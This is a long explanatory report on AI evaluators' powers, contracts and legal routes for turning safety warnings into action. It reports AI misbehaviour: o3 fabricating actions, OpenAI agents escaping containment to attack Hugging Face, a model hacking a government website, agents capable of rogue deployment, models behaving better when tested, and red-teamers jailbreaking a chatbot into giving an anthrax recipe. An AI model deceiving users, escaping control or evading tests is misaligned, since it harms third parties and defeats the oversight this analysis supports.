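# Do independent AI evaluators' warnings lead to action when the evaluators cannot order a halt?

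## Who the evaluators are and how a warning becomes a decision

Independent AI evaluators are people and organisations outside the companies that build advanced AI models. These companies, called developers, train the models and decide on their use and release. Evaluators test a developer's models or its safety practices and reach their own conclusions. They include nonprofits, businesses and government bodies. They generally cannot stop a developer from training, using or releasing a model, so their findings make a difference only if someone else acts on them.

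An evaluator typically gives a model questions or scenarios and studies how it responds. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as breaking into a computer network. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying, and a few examine the developer's safety procedures instead of the model. A pre-release evaluation takes place shortly before launch, on a version close to the final one. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that lobbies for outside checks on AI companies, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

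### The organisations and who pays them

Most outside evaluations happen because a developer agrees to them or pays for them. In both cases the developer controls the terms, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. It is therefore worth knowing who funds each evaluator.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit and probably the best-known independent evaluator. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral outsider should develop the tests, TIME reported in 2024. METR measures how long and complicated a task an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) can complete. It also studies whether agents might do things no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. It had 20 employees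 in early 2024. When Business Standard profiled it in September 2026, it had around 35 employees and about $71 million in new funding commitments, and Barnes said it was short of researchers, not money. METR relies on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free model use, and it conceded in a disclosure quoted by NPR that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

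Transluce, a nonprofit that started in 2024, builds AI tools for examining other AI systems. Before OpenAI released its model o3, Transluce found that o3 persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for the user. Transluce's appeal to donors, *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, set a target of $11 million for the year and put the nonprofit's own earnings at about a fifth of its funding. In 2026 Transluce was hiring to grow from 15 employees to more than 30.

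SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone misuse biology. Its income is more mixed. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists a grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, grants from an AI industry forum, government contracts in the US and the EU, and several developers' licences for its tests. Its AI team tripled in size in 2025. SecureBio asks some developers to cover the cost of an assessment but never lets payment depend on the result.

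Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its makers did not intend. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, it ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. It used to depend on philanthropy, including a $2,178,700 grant that the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended in *Apollo Research general support*. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and that it had raised money from investors. Donors still support its governance work and some of its research. A separate arm sells a tool for monitoring AI agents, aimed first at companies at the frontier of building or using them, so some of the developers Apollo tests could also become its customers.

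Among commercial firms, the consultancy Accenture has worked most closely with a developer. In September 2026 Anthropic made it the first embedded evaluator, working inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as an employee. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR found that the two firms' press releases did not address this potential conflict of interest.

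The government institutes depend on developers for access but not for money. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests models before and after release for their use in cyberattacks, the strength of their safeguards, and their ability to act autonomously and influence people. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) gives an eyewitness account of four institute experts working on a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax. They sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.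 It has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell it how they train their models.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which the administration recently renamed, with the acronym CAISSI. It focuses on capabilities relevant to national security, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and in November it had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In June the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including a loan, and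 its staff at less than a third of the British institute's. It adds that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to CAISI.

### System cards, thresholds and danger before release

Outside evaluators' results often reach the public through a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines who ran 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and finds that developers ran 68% of them themselves. The same few outside organisations appear repeatedly, and some have funding from developers whose models they help to test.

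A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. METR prototyped the idea, and many developers have since adopted policies built on it. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra duties begin. For example, OpenAI announced on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework then required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI itself judged that Astra had met the threshold. An outside evaluator can supply evidence for such a rating, but the developer applies the framework.

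The words "during development" matter because developers often use models in-house, which is called internal deployment, before releasing them to the public. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that agents used internally could sabotage research or copy themselves off the company's hardware, and that some of these dangers could arise even in training. A test just before release comes too late to catch any of this. METR compared the situation to research on dangerous pathogens, where precautions start long before deployment.

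By 2026, agents at OpenAI had escaped their isolated environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. Hundreds of agents eventually took part. Apollo Research argued that tests on the final version of the model could not have caught this behaviour because it arose much earlier in development. AFP reported that another OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. A ban on releasing these models would not have prevented either incident.

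### What evaluators actually report

A warning here means a specific statement to a decision-maker that a named system or practice poses a danger. It may or may not include advice. Most evaluators' reports are milder and give only findings or estimates. METR's *Updates* lists mostly summaries of evaluations, reviews of developers' own risk reports and accounts of attempts to defeat their monitoring systems. When METR does describe a danger, it tends to hedge. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents in use inside four large developers "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

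SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 is fairly typical. Its staff had a week in April 2026 to test two unreleased versions of the OpenAI model. The model beat human experts on tests of expert biological knowledge, and its refusals weakened when the testers reworded their requests. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". The summary does not advise OpenAI on whether to release the model. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a later model, SecureBio wrote that it expected its analysis to help OpenAI keep deploying models that lessen the risk of biological misuse.

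Few reports advise against deployment, and few call a danger imminent. So a developer that releases a model after a worrying report has often not overruled anybody, and a tally that counted every worrying finding as an ignored warning would make developers look more reckless than the evidence allows. (It might also let evaluators off lightly, if they soften their conclusions to keep their access. The reports alone cannot settle that.)

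A danger is imminent when someone expects serious harm too soon to wait for the normal decision process. Agents that are copying themselves to outside servers tonight are an imminent danger. A model that may help attackers once it goes on sale next spring is also dangerous, but there is time to hold a meeting about it. Authority to halt is a contractual or legal right to stop training, internal use or release without the developer's consent. An evaluator who can only publish, complain to a minister or quit has influence, perhaps a lot of it, but no authority to halt.

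### Five steps from warning to action

In a hypothetical case, a nonprofit has eight working days to test a new coding model. The developer's staff already use the model, and the developer plans to release it in two weeks. On long tasks, the model sometimes adds a hidden login to the software it writes. For a warning to prevent harm, five things have to go right.

1. Somebody detects the danger. Here the evaluators have time only for short tasks, on which the model behaves well, and they report nothing.
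2. The warning reaches a person who can decide. The evaluators find the hidden logins and tell their contact at the developer, who files the message with forty other comments. The executive who approves releases never sees it.
3. That person believes it. The executive reads the warning, but the company's engineers cannot reproduce the behaviour, and the same nonprofit raised an alarm last year that came to nothing.
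4. The danger outweighs the cost of acting. The executive believes the finding, guesses that the chance of serious harm is one in a hundred, and knows that a rival launches on Monday.
5. Action comes in time. The executive orders a fix that same afternoon. But the staff have used the model for six weeks, and customers are already running software with hidden logins in it.

This kind of time pressure is common. NPR reported that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for the pre-release test of Astra, but SecureBio got four. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an evaluator often needs at least 20. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave better. Access to decision-makers varies too. The chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute wrote directly to the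 prime minister on 29 November 2026 (AI Security Institute, 2026). An evaluator without such connections may know only the person at the developer who arranged the test.

Authority to halt would change the middle of this sequence. The evaluators in the invented case would no longer have to find and convince the right executive, then hope the executive gives the hidden logins more weight than the rival's launch. They would have to weigh the two themselves and consider the chance that they are wrong. The authority would not help them notice a behaviour that appears only on long tasks. It also would not remove the logins from software that customers already have. To keep the logins out of that software, the authority would have had to cover internal use, and the evaluators would have had to arrive six weeks earlier.

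### What can follow a warning

A developer that receives a warning can respond in seven ways, roughly from the strongest to the weakest:

- it stops the release, or stops using the model;
- it delays the release or use;
- it changes them, for example by limiting who gets the model or what the model may do;
- it adds safeguards and otherwise goes ahead as planned;
- it only discloses the problem, usually in the system card;
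- it refuses to act and gives its reasons;
- it does not respond.

One warning can lead to several actions at once, such as a short delay and a new safeguard. A government with power over the developer can also impose a stop, a delay or a change.

None of this shows that the warning was the cause. A developer that adds a safeguard a week after an evaluator's report may have planned it for months, or its own staff may have found the same weakness. Better evidence would be a launch date that moved after the report arrived, or a developer's statement crediting the finding. Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's team of simulated attackers, told The New York Times that when his team passes on a weakness, the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". His account of warnings causing repairs is plausible, but it comes from an evaluator and doesn't show how many of those weaknesses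 the companies would have found without his team.

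## What contracts, company policies and laws allow evaluators to do

Whether a warning leads to action depends partly on the evaluator's powers, which come mostly from contracts and surprisingly little from laws. An evaluator may have any of four relevant powers: to look, to publish, to escalate and to order a halt. Looking means examining models and records and questioning staff. Publishing is usually subject to a redaction right, which lets the developer remove material from a report before publication. Escalating means taking an unresolved concern to someone with more power, such as a board or a government body.

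By December 2026, a few evaluators could examine far more than any of them could a year earlier. They had also gained broader rights to publish, after much negotiation. But no developer or legislature appears to have given a private evaluator the authority to order a halt.

### Ordinary tests before release

Safety frameworks leave outside testing largely to the developer's discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks provide for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI's commits the company to work with third parties "when available and feasible". A developer that skipped outside testing for a particular model could plausibly argue that it had still followed its framework.

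The qualification about availability has a basis. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and its member companies want different things from them. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it wants outsiders to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. This work is useful, but the developer has usually chosen which claims to check.

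METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a typical contract. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the normal safeguards, the model's raw written-out reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its post. An approval right is much stronger than a redaction right because it lets the developer block the entire report. METR disclosed the condition at the top of the post, but readers cannot tell whether the approval process changed anything.

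Anthropic had been more open with its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It gave METR the full text, including the passages it withheld from the public, so METR (2026) could tell readers in a March review how extensive the redactions were and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but the evaluators would have no regulator's legal powers behind them and could rely only on their reports.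 He also wrote that slowing the pace of development did not mean halting training.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the pledge the same day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too. Both pledges were voluntary. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of future legislation.

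Anthropic's first partner in embedded evaluation was Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators would observe models during training, follow deployment decisions and speak directly to staff. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were undecided and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

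Accenture's other business with Anthropic drew an obvious objection. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture had agreed the year before to train 30,000 people on Anthropic's Claude so that they could install it at client companies, and that it sells a security product that runs on Claude. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation, though it told reporters that pooled or government funds should cover it in the long run. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: no ownership or control by a leading developer, no other significant business with one, and no payment that depends on the findings.

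Accenture fails the condition about other business on any ordinary reading of "significant". That doesn't mean its staff would hide a danger. But a serious warning about Claude would also be a warning about a product that Accenture sells, and whoever signed the report would know it. Anthropic's argument for the choice was that Accenture understands how businesses use AI in practice, which is probably true and does nothing to answer the objection. (METR has critics as well. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.)

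METR's own agreement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, goes furthest. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that reports would leak trade secrets. In a follow-up story, which NDTV ran as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had then become more open in them.

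Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, though, Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a risk question really depends on them. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. METR keeps the team separate from its other staff, including those working with Anthropic on other projects.

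Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may object publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. These terms constrain Anthropic, but it still removed a good deal of evidence from METR's report in November.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the top tier of the three it is setting up. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. SecureBio started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after which Anthropic would consider giving it more access. In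 October, Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as early and more limited. That includes its partnership with Accenture, so the near-employee access announced in September was still mostly a plan.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's initial terms were stricter. In July and August 2026, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to study the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two nonprofits had agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own. Under those terms, readers could not have known whether the summary was complete.

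In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces the organisations and sets out common protocols for the scope of the work, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The four agreements differ a great deal. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces most of the terms.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developer's intentions:

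- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

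METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has agreed only provisionally to a second METR assessment, on monitoring, because the two organisations have not yet settled its scope.

Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models the public knows least about. Both sides intend a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would also learn how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. This would give outsiders a rare look at what a developer does with a warning.

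The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of AI models. It will monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He has a point, although debugging may well prevent more harm than a report would.

Apollo's agreement includes an unusual attestation rule. If an OpenAI engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was off for a week in October, for example, Apollo may not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule gives some protection against publishing gossip. It also means that the developer hears about an employee's tip before the public does, and that an employee who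 wants to remain anonymous has to worry about how OpenAI will confirm the story.

OpenAI also restricts access to its employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, explains that Apollo may talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

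Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that this is not the employee-like access Altman promised. She compared it to being an employee who may discuss the company only with approved coworkers. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under study.

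The critics are right that the agreements fall short of the pledge. An evaluator who leaves after six weeks is not in the position of an employee. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed, and none of the four organisations is to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI has a better case if the standard is its later promise to the White House. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the agreements to that promise, and Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly fulfil it. He also thinks that four credible organisations with some access are clearly better than none, which seems hard to dispute.

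### Who can halt inside a developer

The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced do not let evaluators stop a training run or a release. People inside the companies can, so an evaluator's warning has to reach one of them.

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has the clearest authority over model releases. It is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments in exchange for not opposing the change. Under those commitments, the committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds.

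It is less clear whether the committee can do as much about internal deployment, where the attack on Hugging Face began. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, observes that employees made the important decisions in that episode, including how closely to supervise the models and how soon to resume training. It argues that the commitments cover such decisions and that the nonprofit is accountable for them. On that reading, employees made decisions that the committee had the authority to make.

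Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of the company's board, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can therefore change who runs Anthropic, but it cannot itself order anyone to hold back a model. A trustee who received an alarming report from METR could raise it with the directors, who could instruct or replace the chief executive. This might work well against a gradual decline in standards, but it would be a poor way to deal with an imminent danger. The founding terms in 2023 also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

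Charnock and colleagues recommend that an embedded evaluator be able to escalate a serious concern to either body, but the published terms of the two companies' agreements do not guarantee evaluators a hearing there.

### Promises to governments

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. Each also agreed that an independent committee of its board would receive the internal and external reviewers' reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated" (quoted in The Western Journal's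 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

That last commitment matters most for a warning because it lets an outside evaluator go beyond its contact in the company to people who can overrule management, and makes those people responsible for a repair. But the board decides what counts as remedied, and nobody outside the company can enforce the promise. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

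According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), the White House later announced, on 3 December, that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start a month before anyone has settled the standards they are supposed to check.

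Government institutes also depend on consent. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign agreements with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* calls them voluntary. Neither institute can insist on seeing a model or forbid its release. This became a problem with the release of GPT-5.5. The British institute found a weakness in the model's safeguards and OpenAI said it had fixed it, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for the repair. Because the institutes are part of government, they can at least easily raise concerns with ministers, who can pass laws or put pressure on a company. But CAISI can no longer publish its assessments.

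### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, though the law does not require them to use outside evaluators.

SB 53 also requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The narrow definition of an incident limits how useful these rules are for evaluators' warnings. Three of the four kinds require that harm has already occurred: death or injury from a stolen model, death or injury from a loss of control, or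 harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But the deception does not count if it occurs in a test designed to elicit it, which is how evaluators usually find deception.

SB 53 requires the developer to report critical safety incidents. An evaluator may also send its own report, because the law requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, but a confidentiality agreement may make this risky. The law's new whistleblower protections cover a developer's employees who work on the risk of such incidents, but an embedded evaluator is employed by another organization.

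The law does have one indirect effect on halting. If a developer's published framework promises to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, breaking that promise can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the attorney general can seek. An evaluator's finding that the safeguards do not work could be important evidence. But the developer can amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can also sue on other grounds. In November it sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face four months earlier.

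Illinois's SB 315 goes further on audits. Its central duty, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires a large developer to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. This makes outside review mandatory, but the audit covers only compliance. In the case of the coding model that sometimes adds hidden logins to software, the auditor could correctly conclude that the developer had complied with everything if its framework didn't cover hidden logins.

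Illinois requires developers to undergo an annual audit and receive a report, but even a damning audit would leave a developer free to release its model. The developer doesn't have to wait or make a repair because the auditor says so. A duty to obey the auditor would amount to giving the auditor authority to halt. A duty to respond would be stronger than a duty to be audited but weaker than a duty to obey, because the developer would have to either fix the problem or explain why it will not. The accord's promise about remediation resembles a duty to respond but has no legal force.

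The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It gave evaluators no veto, but their warnings would have mattered in court, because a developer that released a model after a credible warning would have had trouble arguing that the risk was reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite removed the prohibition. The rewritten act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

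### Where a state can refuse

The European Union has both a duty to use outside evaluators and a public authority that can restrict a model, but the two are separate. The duty is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter commits signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal because there are few evaluators.

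The evaluators' available reports then go to the Commission's AI Office with the developer's own report on the model, as far as confidentiality permits. A warning in them therefore reaches an authority that can act on it. The developer usually has to send its report by the time it puts the model on the market, so the Office may read about a danger when customers are already using the model.

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The AI Office can demand access to the model, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation by issuing a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. This is perhaps the clearest example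 in AI law of a formal warning by outsiders. The AI Office must consider the alert but does not have to agree with it.

Under Article 93 the Commission can then request that a developer comply with the act, reduce a serious and substantiated systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The independent experts can only report their findings, and the Commission decides whether to act on them. The articles also concern models on the European market, so they do little about dangers that arise during training or internal deployment in California.

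China controls releases at an earlier point. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials test the service, and in practice the company cannot launch it until they accept the filing, which they can refuse to do. The assessment deals largely with forbidden political content and other harmful output, and the rules exempt services that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A company may hire an outside body to carry out the assessment, but as in the EU, outside experts can only advise, and the authority to halt belongs to officials.

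### The four powers compared

These texts cannot show how anyone uses the powers they grant. A board committee with authority to halt may never hear of a problem, and the Commission may hesitate for months before it restricts a popular model. An evaluator with no formal power may get a launch postponed with one call to a worried executive. Developers bargain hard over publication, which suggests that they expect reports to affect them. It is weaker evidence that they expect to change their models in response.

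The table below shows what evaluators could do under the main arrangements in December 2026. "Halt" refers to the evaluator's own authority to order a halt, unless the entry names someone else.

| Arrangement | Look | Publish | Escalate | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test before release, such as METR's of GPT-5.6 Sol | What the developer supplies | With the developer's approval | No agreed route | No |
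| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's access, with three exclusions | Yes; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | To a board committee, if Anthropic applies the accord | No |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | With Anthropic's approval | As for METR | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models and records; approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions and the attestation rule | To a board committee, if OpenAI applies the accord | No |
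| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests and selected models | Nothing on models in internal use only | As for Apollo | No |
| White House accord | Whether the developer's controls work | No stated right | To a board committee | No |
| CAISI and the UK institute | By voluntary agreement | UK institute yes; CAISI not since June 2026 | Within government | No |
| State laws | Illinois: a yearly audit of compliance | Developers must publish their frameworks | California: anyone may report an incident to the state | No |
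| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with two exceptions | Depends on the contract | Reports go to the AI Office | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | Appointed experts can get access, including to source code | No independent right | To the AI Office | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| China's filing rules | A company may hire an outside assessor | No stated right | Assessment goes to the regulator | The regulator can refuse a public launch |

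## When a decision-maker has reason to heed a warning: the theory

Whether a decision-maker has reason to heed a warning depends on how likely the warning is to be right, how bad the harm would be, how much would be lost by delaying, and who would bear the harm and the loss. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how these factors combine.

### A worked example

Imagine 1,000 new AI models, 20 of which (2%) would cause severe harm if their developers released them unchanged. An evaluator tests them all. It warns about 80% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, about 10% of the safe ones. That makes 16 correct warnings and 98 false alarms. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a model with a warning is really dangerous:

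(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

The warning has multiplied the risk by seven, and yet about six warnings in seven are false alarms.

Now suppose that a delay causes a loss of 1 unit, that the harm causes a loss of 50, and that a delay gives the developer enough time to remove the danger. Releasing a model after a warning then has an expected loss of 0.14 × 50, or about 7, compared with 1 for halting. Society loses much less by halting, even though most such halts would turn out to be unnecessary.

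The developer may see it differently, because other people bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. If the developer bears a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss from releasing the model is only 0.7, less than the cost of the delay. So a developer can believe the evaluator completely and still have a selfish reason to release the model.

The developer may also have a cheaper option than halting. Suppose a safeguard costs 0.2 and halves the danger. The developer's total cost is then 0.55, compared with 0.7 for ignoring the warning and 1 for halting. Society's total cost is 3.7, which is much lower than if the developer did nothing but much higher than if it halted. This is a reason to expect developers to respond to warnings with new safeguards more often than with delays.

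Publication can change the developer's choice. If the developer would lose more than 0.3 by ignoring a public warning, through lost customers, departing staff or trouble with regulators, it does better to halt than to ignore the warning. When the safeguard is available, though, publicity leads to a halt only if readers consider the safeguard inadequate and their disapproval causes the developer a loss of at least 0.45.

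The results are very sensitive to false alarms. The table keeps everything else fixed and leaves out the safeguard.

| False alarms among safe models | Chance of harm after a warning | Society's expected loss if the developer ignores it | Developer's own expected loss | Publicity cost needed for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62% | 31 | 3.1 | None |
| 5% | 25% | 12 | 1.2 | None |
| 10% | 14% | 7.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
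| 20% | 7.5% | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 3.2% | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

If the false-alarm rate is below about 6.5%, the developer halts out of self-interest, even without public embarrassment. At a rate of 50%, heeding the warning is still better for society than ignoring it, but only slightly. Much of this is because the starting risk is low. When 98% of models are safe, even a careful evaluator produces many false alarms.

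The example also shows when an evaluation wastes money. If every warning leads to a halt, society's expected cost per model falls from 1 to about 0.31. If the developer releases every model regardless, the cost stays at 1, plus the price of the tests. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a more general result they call "no value without a contingent repair". If a company cannot make repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, its losses from failures are the same with or without an evaluation.

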